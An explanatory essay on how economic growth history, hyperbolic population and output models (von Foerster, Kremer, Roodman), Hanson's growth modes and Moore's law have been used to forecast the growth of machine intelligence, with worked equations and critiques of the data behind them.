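# Economic growth and Moore's law as models for the growth of machine intelligence

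## What is being compared, and the arithmetic of growth

Forecasters who ask how fast machine intelligence might improve have long drawn on the growth of the world economy and on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at a regular pace. They do so because AI has so little history of its own. The best-known series on what AI systems can do, kept by the evaluation organisation METR, starts in 2019, while estimates of world output go back to 10,000 BCE and beyond, and records of computing power cover many decades. Anyone forecasting the next ten years of AI therefore has to decide how far these longer records apply to it.

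### Three uses of growth history

The simplest use of these models is to take a quantity that has followed a regular trend, such as transistors per chip, and extend the trend. This works as long as whatever produced the trend keeps operating.

Arguing from precedent is looser. The Industrial Revolution raised the pace of economic growth many times over, so such a change is possible, and past changes give some idea of how large and how sudden the next might be. A forecaster who argues this way has to assume that the arrival of capable AI is the same kind of event.

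A forecaster can also borrow a mechanism from economics. Economists have written equations to explain growth, for example ones in which researchers produce ideas that make later researchers more productive. Replacing the researchers with AI systems turns such an equation into a model of AI progress. This requires the equation to be right about causes and someone to measure its parameters for AI.

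The choice matters because one record can support very different forecasts. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) recounts asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart that extended Moore's law at its historical pace past the point where a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the law going. Yudkowsky thought the law should instead speed up, since it depends on the work of engineers. If human engineers double computing speed every 18 months, engineers who themselves run on those computers would need 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the next and 4.5 for the one after, and all the doublings together would take 36 months. Yudkowsky did not believe the 36-month figure, but he did believe that faster researchers should push growth above the old curve.

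Two respectable habits of thought lie behind this disagreement. Psychologists have found that people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining the steps ahead. They call this taking the "outside view", and the economist Robin Hanson has recommended it for machine intelligence, using past economic transitions for comparison. The other side draws on a warning that the economist Robert Lucas gave in 1976. Unemployment and inflation had moved along a stable curve, but the curve shifted once the US Federal Reserve tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. A pattern observed under one set of conditions may not hold when those conditions change, and handing AI research to AI would be a large change.

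According to Yudkowsky, Hanson replies that new mechanisms are far too easy to invent, and that a theory should first be shown to work on cases where data are plentiful. That complaint is fair, but the outside view doesn't determine which comparison to use. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and one online commenter chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", a class with a success rate of zero. Growth records also don't follow a single pattern. Scientific papers have doubled about every 27 years, while book production in Europe rose faster than exponentially after the printing press. A forecaster who uses one such record as the model for AI needs a reason for choosing it, and that reason will usually be a claim about mechanism.

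### Growth of capability and growth of the economy

People use "acceleration" to mean either that AI capability will grow faster and faster or that AI will make the economy do so. I. J. Good proposed that machines able to design better machines would set off a runaway process, an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky writes on his first page that this idea "is not the same thesis" as a general economic speedup.

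His example is a model Hanson published in 1998. Hanson imagined computers running emulations of scanned human brains, so that money spent on hardware buys skilled labour directly. The world economy in his model doubles in months. It accelerates because there are many more workers, even though no mind in the model is smarter than the smartest human or invents a smarter successor.

Conversely, a laboratory's systems might improve very quickly for a year while world output barely moved, because few firms had installed them or because the remaining work still needed people, factories and permits. Faster research is distinct from both AI improvement and output growth. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers AI that compresses a century of technological progress into a few years. How much that progress raised output would depend on what people built with it.

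The economic claim has the advantage of a unit, so statisticians could check it. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, cites a definition of "transformative" AI as AI that makes gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, grow by 20 to 30 percent annually. The report's own threshold for explosive growth is above 30 percent.

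Capability has no agreed unit, and whether its growth looks exponential or linear can depend on the scale used. For example, when a fixed chess program's computing power grows exponentially, its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rises linearly.

Many modellers avoid the problem by tracking efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing can do. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that these models describe an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, with more and more work done at the same level of intelligence. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, had already complained of the same gap, a "notable lack of models" of an intelligence explosion proper.

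### Growth rates, doubling times and one equation

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a given time, and the doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. At a constant rate, the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so a quantity growing 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing 10 percent a year doubles in about 7. Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, even if it is slow. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage keeps rising.

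One equation covers most of the cases in the literature:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

$A$ is the quantity that grows, such as population, output, knowledge or the capability of an AI system. The left side is the amount added per unit of time, $k$ sets the overall pace, and $r$ is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate, $kA^{r-1}$. When $r = 1$, the growth rate doesn't depend on $A$, so growth is exponential. When $r$ is above 1, the growth rate rises as $A$ grows, and growth is hyperbolic. When $r$ is below 1, the growth rate falls as $A$ grows. Growth is linear at $r = 0$, with the same amount added each year, and slower than linear when $r$ is negative.

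Past progress raises $r$ by supplying tools and people for further progress, but lowers it by using up the easy discoveries. Charles Jones's theory of semi-endogenous growth, in which ideas get harder to find, starts from the second effect.

For example, if $A$ starts at 1 and $k$ is 0.1 per year, every curve initially grows at 10 percent a year. The solutions are $(1 + t/20)^2$ for $r = ½$, $e^{t/10}$ for $r = 1$, and $10/(10 - t)$ for $r = 2$.

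| Year | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

With $r = 1$, each doubling takes 6.9 years. With $r = ½$, the first doubling takes 8.3 years, the second 11.7 and the third 16.6. With $r = 2$, the first takes 5 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into ten years, so the curve reaches infinity at year ten. Yudkowsky's figure of 36 months comes from the same arithmetic.

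Any exponent above 1 leads to the same end. David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gives the general formula; Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes it with $B = r - 1$, and in the notation used here the date of infinity is

$$t^* = \frac{A_0^{\,1-r}}{k(r-1)}$$

where $A_0$ is the starting value. Lower $r$ from 2 to 1.1 in the example and infinity moves from year 10 to year 100.

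Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. This is easy to miss when the equation uses a power of $A$, because exponential growth then requires $r$ to be exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge case. If a general function $f(A)$ replaces $A^r$, each small increase in $A$ takes a time of $1/f(A)$ per unit, and $A$ reaches infinity at a finite date only if these times, added up from the starting value onward, have a finite total. For $f(A) = A \log A$ the total is infinite, so growth is doubly exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg recounts that the computer scientist Hans Moravec found the same boundary in his own equations: a logarithmic factor gave double-exponential growth, and squaring the logarithm gave infinity at a finite date.

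### How to read an infinite forecast

A finite-time singularity is the date at which a curve goes to infinity. Hardly anyone takes it literally, and Ord is not sure that anybody working on these models does.

Some economists have rejected the model because it reaches infinity in finite time. Robert Solow, who built the standard model of steady growth, joked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass every bound eventually and quite another to pass any bound you name before Christmas. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen proposed a test based on this objection, under which knowledge must not become infinite in finite time or start from nothing at a finite date in the past. Only $r = 1$ passes; the $r = ½$ curve above, for example, hits zero twenty years before the start. Sandberg objects that the test requires a model to hold for all time, which nobody asks of other simplified models. Newton's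 and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, and physicists use them with confidence away from those points. Sandberg's objection seems right. A model should be judged by how well it fits what has happened and whether its mechanism is credible.

The singularity does set a deadline, since something the equation leaves out must take over before $t^*$. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, the plain-language companion to his paper, Roodman (2020) discusses several candidates, including delay. Calculus treats innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps that spread instantly, while real inventions arrive in lumps and take time to adopt. Including this delay keeps $A$ finite, but growth is still explosive. If the $r = 2$ example moves in yearly steps, with each year's gain computed from the level at the start of that year, $A$ is only 6.1 in year ten but has passed 16,000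 by year fifteen.

A shortage of resources could also stop growth. In one simulation, Roodman added a stock of natural resources that economic activity depletes. The take-off used up the stock, and output fell to zero. The real economy could therefore level off or collapse even if the equation used to model it has a singularity. People would presumably also change how much they consume and invest as conditions changed, which his equations do not allow for.

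A model that must fail before year ten can still be important. On the $r = 2$ curve, $A$ rises from 10 to 100 between year 9 and year 9.9. Ord notes that a hyperbola might fit for only a short time and still describe a very wide range of capabilities.

### Why a short record rarely settles the shape

After two years, the three curves in the table are at 1.21, 1.22 and 1.25. A measurement error of a few percent would hide the difference between a process that is slowing down and one that will reach infinity in eight years. An S-curve is also hard to recognize early, because its first part is almost exactly exponential. The limiting term in its equation stays tiny until $A$ nears its ceiling.

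METR's main measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of those data, fitted four shapes: an exponential, two that can grow faster than exponentially, and an S-curve. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed. For a horizon of 125 years of human work, the exponential gave a mean date of July 2032 and the quadratic, which is super-exponential, gave December 2029. The S-curve almost never reached that horizon. The analyst also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity, and the estimated date of the singularity hardly moved from the starting assumption. In the discussion below the post, a METR researcher suggested that the data back to 2019 would favour the exponential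 or something slightly faster. The analyst refitted the curves with the older models included, and the four shapes still scored much alike.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the METR data available early that year and estimated that the fastest growth had already passed. They offered this as evidence that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a forecast of their own.

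When the data cannot determine the shape of the growth curve, the forecast depends on the shape the forecaster assumes. The AI Futures model, a published forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that changing this parameter from 0.92 to 1, or from super-exponential to exponential growth, moves the date from July 2034 to some time after 2045. METR (2026) makes the same criticism in a note on the limits of its measure, saying that the model's result is highly sensitive to the degree of acceleration, "which we have little data on".

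Longer records help with this, but the choice of starting date then matters. The growth of world output has sped up enormously over the past 10,000 years. Roodman points out, however, that output per person in the United States has grown at a steady 1.7 percent or so a year over the past two centuries. Fitting the equation to the long record gives an exponent well above 1, while the American record since 1820 alone gives little reason to doubt that the exponent equals 1.

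## Hyperbolic growth of population and world output

The exponent above 1 in the long record is an old finding. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. The forecast still deserves attention because it was fairly accurate for three decades and an economist later found a plausible mechanism behind it.

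The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle, and this gives an S-curve. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people might differ from flies because they can communicate. People who cooperate are in effect playing a joint game against nature, and a larger coalition may play it better. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people and used the data to find out how steeply. The result was

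$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $t$ the calendar year. Because the power is so close to 1, population roughly doubles each time the years remaining before 2026.87 fall by half. The growth exponent $r$ is $1 + 1/0.99$, or about 2.01. The historical estimates lay within about 7 percent of the curve on average, and the margin on the date was five and a half years either way.

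Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite number of people. He wanted an argument for population control, and the paper calls for cutting the birth rate by about half.

The table compares the formula's value at the start of each year with population figures that the economist Michael Kremer later compiled and, for 2024, with a United Nations figure reported in HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*.

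| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | under 8.2 |
| 2024 | 63.0 | 8.2 |

For thirty years after publication, the world's population was larger than the doomsday curve predicted. In 1987 Umpleby titled an article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that population fell behind the curve around 1993, but Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, wrote that it was still ahead in 1994.

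Population growth rates showed that the forecast was failing before the total did. The formula implies growth of 1.6 percent a year in the 1960s, 1.9 percent in the 1970s and 2.4 percent in the 1980s, but the actual rates were 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 percent. Growth had therefore stopped accelerating at least a decade before the total fell below the curve.

### Kremer's model of people and ideas

Von Foerster's team offered a curve and a suggestion about coalitions, but no economic explanation. Kremer (1993) supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He started from the fact that an idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, a world with twice as many people gets twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them.

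The model has four steps. Output $Y$ depends on technology $A$ and population $P$, with the amount of land fixed:

$$Y = A P^{\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is below 1, so each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the one before. Output per person is $AP^{\alpha-1}$.

Next comes Thomas Malthus's assumption about population. When income per person is above some subsistence level $\bar{y}$, population grows until income has fallen back to it, and when income is below that level, population shrinks. Setting output per person equal to $\bar{y}$ and solving for population gives

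$$P = \left(\frac{A}{\bar{y}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Better technology thus increases the population but not income per person. If land's share of output is a third, $\alpha$ is two-thirds, and doubling the level of technology supports eight times the population.

The third step is about invention. Kremer assumed that each person raises technology by a given percentage, whatever its current level, so that

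$$\frac{dA}{dt} = g P A$$

where $g$ is research productivity per person. The growth rate of technology is therefore $gP$.

Finally, the formula for $P$ implies that population's growth rate is $1/(1-\alpha)$ times that of technology. Putting in $gP$ gives a growth rate of $gP/(1-\alpha)$, and multiplying by $P$ turns it into the amount added per year:

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha} P^2$$

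This is hyperbolic growth with $r = 2$, almost exactly the exponent that von Foerster's team had found by fitting.

The third step looks like the weakest, given Jones's point that ideas get harder to find. Kremer allowed for this by considering an extreme case in which each person adds a fixed absolute amount to technology, so the same effort yields a shrinking percentage gain. Population growth is still hyperbolic, with $r$ at about 5/3, because better technology supports more people, and the extra people more than make up for the extra difficulty. This result depends entirely on population responding to technology as Malthus said it does.

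To test the model, Kremer assembled population estimates from one million BC, when there were perhaps 125,000 early humans, to 1990. He regressed the growth rate in each of 37 periods on population at the start of the period. The fitted line passed through zero and sloped upward, as it should if the theory is right. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth, and population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. When he let the exponent vary, his estimates of $r$ ranged from 1.9 to 2.4. Extrapolating from the 1960 population with Kremer's slope, population would become infinite in about 2023.

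A regression like this can't show that people caused the ideas. Kremer's more original evidence came from regions that had lost contact with one another. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If technology depends on the number of inventors, larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then mainland Australia. The Tasmanians lacked boomerangs and fire-making, and the last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer put the probability of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120.

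Kremer's model matches the order of the regions better than their population densities. To reproduce the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer had to assume that population affected growth about six times as strongly as in his regressions. Even then, the model gave the Americas 0.06 people per square kilometre, against an estimated 0.36. Five regions are also a very small sample, and a large landmass may have had advantages besides its number of inventors, such as more kinds of crops and animals. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that technology speeds up at the same pace everywhere regardless of population.

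### Why population left the curve

Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts instantly to technology. But there is a limit to how fast population can grow, while technology in the model grows faster and faster. Eventually population can't keep up, and income per person rises above subsistence.

In poor societies, higher incomes meant more surviving children, but in rich ones they have meant fewer. Economists' explanations include more education and the rising value of parents' time, especially women's. Kremer therefore replaced the Malthusian assumption with a curve on which population growth first rises with income and then falls. In this fuller model, the acceleration raises incomes until people have fewer children, so population growth eventually slows without famine or overcrowding.

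This matches what happened. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who puts the peak in the early 1960s, only a few years after the doomsday paper. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, about the cut that von Foerster and his colleagues wanted. They had discussed achieving it through laws and heavy taxes on large families.

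Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes earlier growth as a loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. After about 1960, more output no longer led to proportionally more people, because the gains went into higher incomes. The loop did not stop altogether, since rich societies can still move a larger share of their people into research, but that share cannot exceed 100 percent.

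### Roodman's fit to world output

If higher output no longer leads to a larger population, population is a poor measure of how much a society can innovate. In his work for Open Philanthropy, Roodman used gross world product instead. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019. For most of that time, the output figures are little more than population figures multiplied by a subsistence income, because nearly everybody was poor. The two series diverge only in the last two centuries.

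Roodman also wanted to account for random events. A plague or a war shrinks the economy, and a smaller economy innovates more slowly, so the shock affects growth long afterwards. The usual method of fitting a smooth curve and treating deviations from it as errors ignores this lasting effect. Roodman instead used stochastic calculus, which is also used to price stock options. It let him model random shocks at every instant, with growth continuing from the level of output after each shock. He hoped that infinite output would be possible but not inevitable in such a model.

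In Roodman's model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power $B$, which equals $r - 1$. He estimates that $B$ is about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BCE, so $r$ is about 1.55. Growth accelerates less sharply than in the population models, since each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before, rather than half as long.

Roodman then ran the fitted model 10,000 times from the Stone Age. In one of the runs he plotted, output exploded by 3000 BCE, and in others it had not exploded by 5000 CE. The median date of the explosion was 1527. For runs starting from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. That range reflects uncertainty about the median date, assuming the model is correct. Adding randomness did not remove the infinity, since the chance of output never exploding was so small that he compared it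 to one atom among all those in the universe.

Roodman also looked for periods where the model failed. He fitted it to the data up to a given year, simulated the following period many times, and checked where the true figure fell among the results. The 1820 figure was at the 95th percentile, and the next two, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th. Three such results in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern and was not just a chance run of high growth. All four figures since 1990 were low compared with the simulated results.

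On a hyperbolic curve with $B = 0.55$ that reaches infinity in 2047, world output would have been growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. It actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of less than 4 percent a year. Projecting infinite output in 2047 therefore assumes that growth will return to this curve.

Roodman also studied models with several inputs, which showed the same instability. In his simplest example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (people's skills) and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Suppose investment doubles every input over a generation. Doubling labour, capital and human capital doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy then adds four units to each input, tripling it from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

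Solow's model avoids this result because it assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate, regardless of investment. Roodman finds this implausible over the long run, since richer societies spend more on research. When investment can improve technology, the inputs in his models tend either to explode or to decay. He concludes that "stable models of long-term development" are unrealistic, and he takes the infinities as a sign that output could someday shoot up or collapse. He considers AI the most plausible cause of the next explosion if the long-run pattern continues.

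### How much the ancient record can bear

All these fits depend on figures for periods when few people kept counts. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reports that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The estimates for earlier dates are no better. Hanson (2000) notes that their author never published them in a peer-reviewed journal and cited no sources.

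Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little support for it. Growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single step up at that time fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. The best-grounded archaeological data were, if anything, slightly at odds with the trend. He also thought Kremer's model overstates how much premodern growth came from innovation.

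The ancient part of the trend is sensitive to errors in the population estimates. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, growth clearly accelerated, from 0.037 percent a year before the year 1 to 0.061 percent after it. But if the true population in the year 1 was one and a half times as large, or 255 million, growth slowed from 0.042 percent a year to 0.034 percent.

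The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying below Garfinkel's post, accepted that errors of this size were likely. But he argued that if the figures are too poor to use, they can't count against continuous acceleration either, and one has to judge by which story was more plausible beforehand. He preferred continuous acceleration with random disturbances, because a series of separate eras needs more parameters to describe. He added that people believe in separate eras largely because of the same kind of historical guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts. The better figures available since 1500 show the growth rate rising over several centuries rather than jumping from one steady level to another.

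Garfinkel answered that a change from farming to industry could have taken several centuries, so gradual acceleration after 1500 fits both accounts. New crops from the Americas also raised population in that period, which could happen only once. He doubted that one equation could describe the economies of foragers, farmers and factory workers, which grew for such different reasons.

Roodman pointed out in the discussion that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate is proportional to size, which means $B = 1$. A singularity requires only that $B$ be above zero, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. Rejecting Kremer's exponent of exactly 1 therefore does not answer the question in Garfinkel's title.

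Roodman is right about the mathematics here, but its implications are limited. Garfinkel had also run a regression on population data up to 1700, leaving the exponent free, and found a plausible range for $B$ of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for exponential growth. Christiano thought such a regression too sensitive to noise and preferred to compare growth over widely spaced dates, but those comparisons depend on the same doubtful figure for the year 1. The evidence that $B$ is positive therefore comes mainly from the acceleration of the last few centuries, which Garfinkel explains as a single step.

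The date of the singularity also depends on the size of $B$. Starting from 3 percent growth, the model reaches infinity in 33 years for $B = 1$, 61 years for $B = 0.55$ and 333 years for $B = 0.1$, so the singularity falls within this century only if $B$ is fairly large.

Roodman was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, given his own results for the nineteenth century. He pointed out that this does not necessarily imply a calmer future, because someone who sees history as a series of jumps, as Hanson does, can expect another. Garfinkel's evidence is a good reason not to treat 2047 as a forecast, but it is much weaker evidence that growth cannot speed up again.

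### Machines in place of people

If machines could do the work of human researchers, firms and governments could buy more machines as output grew, which would restore the broken link between output and the number of researchers. A commenter on *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, the blogger Scott Alexander's essay on this history, concluded that growth will return to its hyperbolic path once AI reaches the level of human researchers. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy develops the same idea with formal growth models.

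In Kremer's terms, machines would replace the Malthusian step. Human population stopped keeping pace with technology because people reproduce slowly and because they chose smaller families as they grew richer. Neither reason applies to machines. Factories can build computers much faster than parents can raise children, and owners will keep adding machines as long as each one earns more than it costs.

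This inference depends on the half of Kremer's model in which more researchers produce proportionally more progress, or at least enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. It doesn't depend on the curve fitting the year 5000 BC. Garfinkel's criticism still matters, because the long population record was the most impressive evidence for that half of the model. Without that record, the support consists of evidence from the isolated regions, modern studies of research, and the general argument that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it.

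The machines would also have to replace researchers, not just help them. If some of the work still required people, the number of people would continue to limit research as a whole, and the feedback loop would be only partly closed. Chips, energy and materials might also become scarce, as land did for farmers.

Progress in Kremer's model, as with Hanson's emulated workers, speeds up because the number of researchers grows, not because they become cleverer. AI capability would accelerate only if enough of the machine researchers worked on AI, and if their work was as productive as Kremer assumed research on technology in general to be.

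## World history as a series of growth modes

The same record can also be read as a series of very long periods of roughly constant growth, with a fairly quick move to a much higher rate between one period and the next. Robin Hanson calls each period a growth mode. According to Roodman, Hanson was the first to study economic output, and not just population, over such a long span. Hanson concluded that in the next mode, the economy might double about every two weeks.

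### Fitting the modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) starts from estimates of world output that the economic historian Brad De Long derived from population figures. The series has 54 points, only two of them before 10,000 BC. Hanson based those two on research suggesting that there were about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. He measured output in units of the amount needed to support one person at subsistence.

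Hanson's first model adds exponential curves together. The fast-growing ones start out tiny, and each in turn becomes the largest. With four curves, the average error was 1.8 percent. The best hyperbolic curve had an error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004. The four doubling times were 230,000 years for hunting, 860 for farming, 58 for a mode Hanson could not identify, and 15 for industry. The unidentified mode seemed to appear only because farming gave way to industry more slowly than a plain sum of exponentials allows.

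Hanson therefore tried a formula that economists use to combine inputs, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form:

$$C = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

Here $x$ is the old mode's output, $y$ is the new mode's, and the power $a$ controls how abruptly one takes over from the other. At $a = 1$ this is the plain sum. With a larger $a$ the switch is sharper, and with $a$ close to zero it is very gradual. Total output grows at a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the weight moves toward the new mode as $y$ outgrows $x$. Three modes were now enough:

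| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest | Doublings of output | Power $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 | none |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 9.2 by 2000 | 0.094 |

Hanson preferred this version, which has as many adjustable parameters as the sum of four exponentials and fits slightly better, with an average error of 1.7 percent. He attributed the high power for farming to its competition with hunting for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and industrial technology improved farms. With these values, farming's weight in the growth rate takes about 2,400 years to rise from a tenth to nine-tenths, and industry's takes about 430.

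The 6.3-year doubling time is the full industrial rate in Hanson's model. World output was doubling only about every 15 years when he wrote because, in the model, the world was still in the middle of the slow change from farming to industry.

### Extrapolating to the next mode

Farming grew 224,000/909, or about 246 times, as fast as hunting. Industry grew 909/6.3, or about 144 times, as fast as farming. If the next speed-up is the same size as one of these, the new doubling time is

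$$\frac{6.3 \text{ years}}{246} \approx 9 \text{ days} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{6.3 \text{ years}}{144} \approx 16 \text{ days}$$

Hanson also treated the evolution of animal brains as an earlier growth mode. The largest brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years, so growth sped up by a factor of about 152 with the change to human hunters. Applying that factor to the next transition gives a doubling time of 15 days. He called the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

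To date the transition, Hanson assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. Industry had already doubled world output more times than farming or hunting had, so the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Brain size had doubled about 16 times, and if industry lasts for as many doublings, the next mode arrives in 2072. Hanson also tried counting only the doublings of a mode's own curve after it becomes the largest. For industry, that count starts in 2020. If industry then doubles 7.6 times, as farming did, at 6.3 years per doubling, the next mode arrives about 48 years later, in 2067. Hunting's 8.9 doublings give 2075, and the 16 doublings of brain size give 2120.

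He also worked out what such a change might look like if it first became noticeable in 2041. In that year, the growth rate would be only 6 percent above its previous level, for example 4.2 percent instead of 4. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had from two million BC to 2040.

### How sensitive the forecast is

The sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well but gives very different results. Its past speed-ups range from about 4 to 267, because it splits the change from farming to industry into two smaller steps. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by these factors gives a new doubling time of between three weeks and four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a mailing-list announcement of this work from June 1998, gave a range of one month to four years. In December 2000, Hanson (2000) wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time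 measured in days.

The best-known version of Hanson's argument is *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum. It uses the observed industrial doubling time of 15 years, so the speed-up from farming is only about 60 times. Hanson wrote that another speed-up of 60 to 250 times would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 gives three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months. The shorter times he gave roughly match the same speed-ups applied to the 6.3-year doubling time in his earlier model.

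Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* draws a different conclusion from the speed-ups of 250 and 60. If every mode is faster than the last by the same factor and lasts for the same number of doublings, each is shorter by that factor, so infinitely many modes fit into a finite time. The essay calls this implausible and suggests that the factor falls to about a quarter of its previous value each time, from 250 to 60 to 15. A speed-up of 15 would cut a doubling time of 15 years to one year.

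| Estimates used | Speed-up | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| CES model, industry at 6.3 years | 246 or 144 | 9 or 16 days |
| Sum of exponentials, industry at 15 years | 4 to 267 | 3 weeks to 4 years |
| Rounded figures, industry at 15 years | 60 or 250 | 3 months or 3 weeks |
| Shrinking speed-ups, industry at 15 years | 15 | 1 year |

The essay offers some independent support for a doubling time of one year. In the 1700s, the number of scientific papers was already doubling every 15 years, long before the economy did, so a fast-growing activity may show the pace of the next mode in advance. Computers and the internet have doubled on the order of once a year. The essay calls this comparison "a shot in the dark". Hanson had noticed the same match between science and industry, and he also mentioned computer hardware, which had doubled every one to two years for decades. But he warned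 that fast-growing parts of an economy almost always slow down as they run into the limits of the whole.

The assumption that speed-ups shrink is no better founded than Hanson's assumption that they stay about the same size, because two numbers cannot determine a trend. Applying the rule to Hanson's preferred estimates, where the speed-ups fall only from 246 to 144, gives a next speed-up of about 84 and a doubling time of 27 days.

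### Testing the pattern

Hanson tested his models by refitting them to data that ended in 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The CES model predicted only a 22-fold increase, mainly because it put the transition to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time was 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data. Hanson concluded that the growth rates were more reliable than the dates.

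The stability of that estimate is not very reassuring, because world output has never doubled in 6.3 years, which would take growth of about 11 percent a year. The CES model gives farming and industry equal weight in 2020, so it predicts growth that year halfway between the two modes' rates, or about 5.5 percent. Actual growth between 2000 and 2019 averaged less than 4 percent. Hanson's data include an upward adjustment for better products, a factor of four since 1800, which De Long himself called "somewhat arbitrary". Spread evenly over two centuries, the adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, not enough to close the gap.

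Slower growth also delays the next transition. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson counted ten doublings of the industrial economy and put the sixteenth in about 2075. Six more doublings between 2008 and 2075 require a doubling time of about 11 years. If each took 19 years, as the latest doubling did, the sixteenth would come around 2120.

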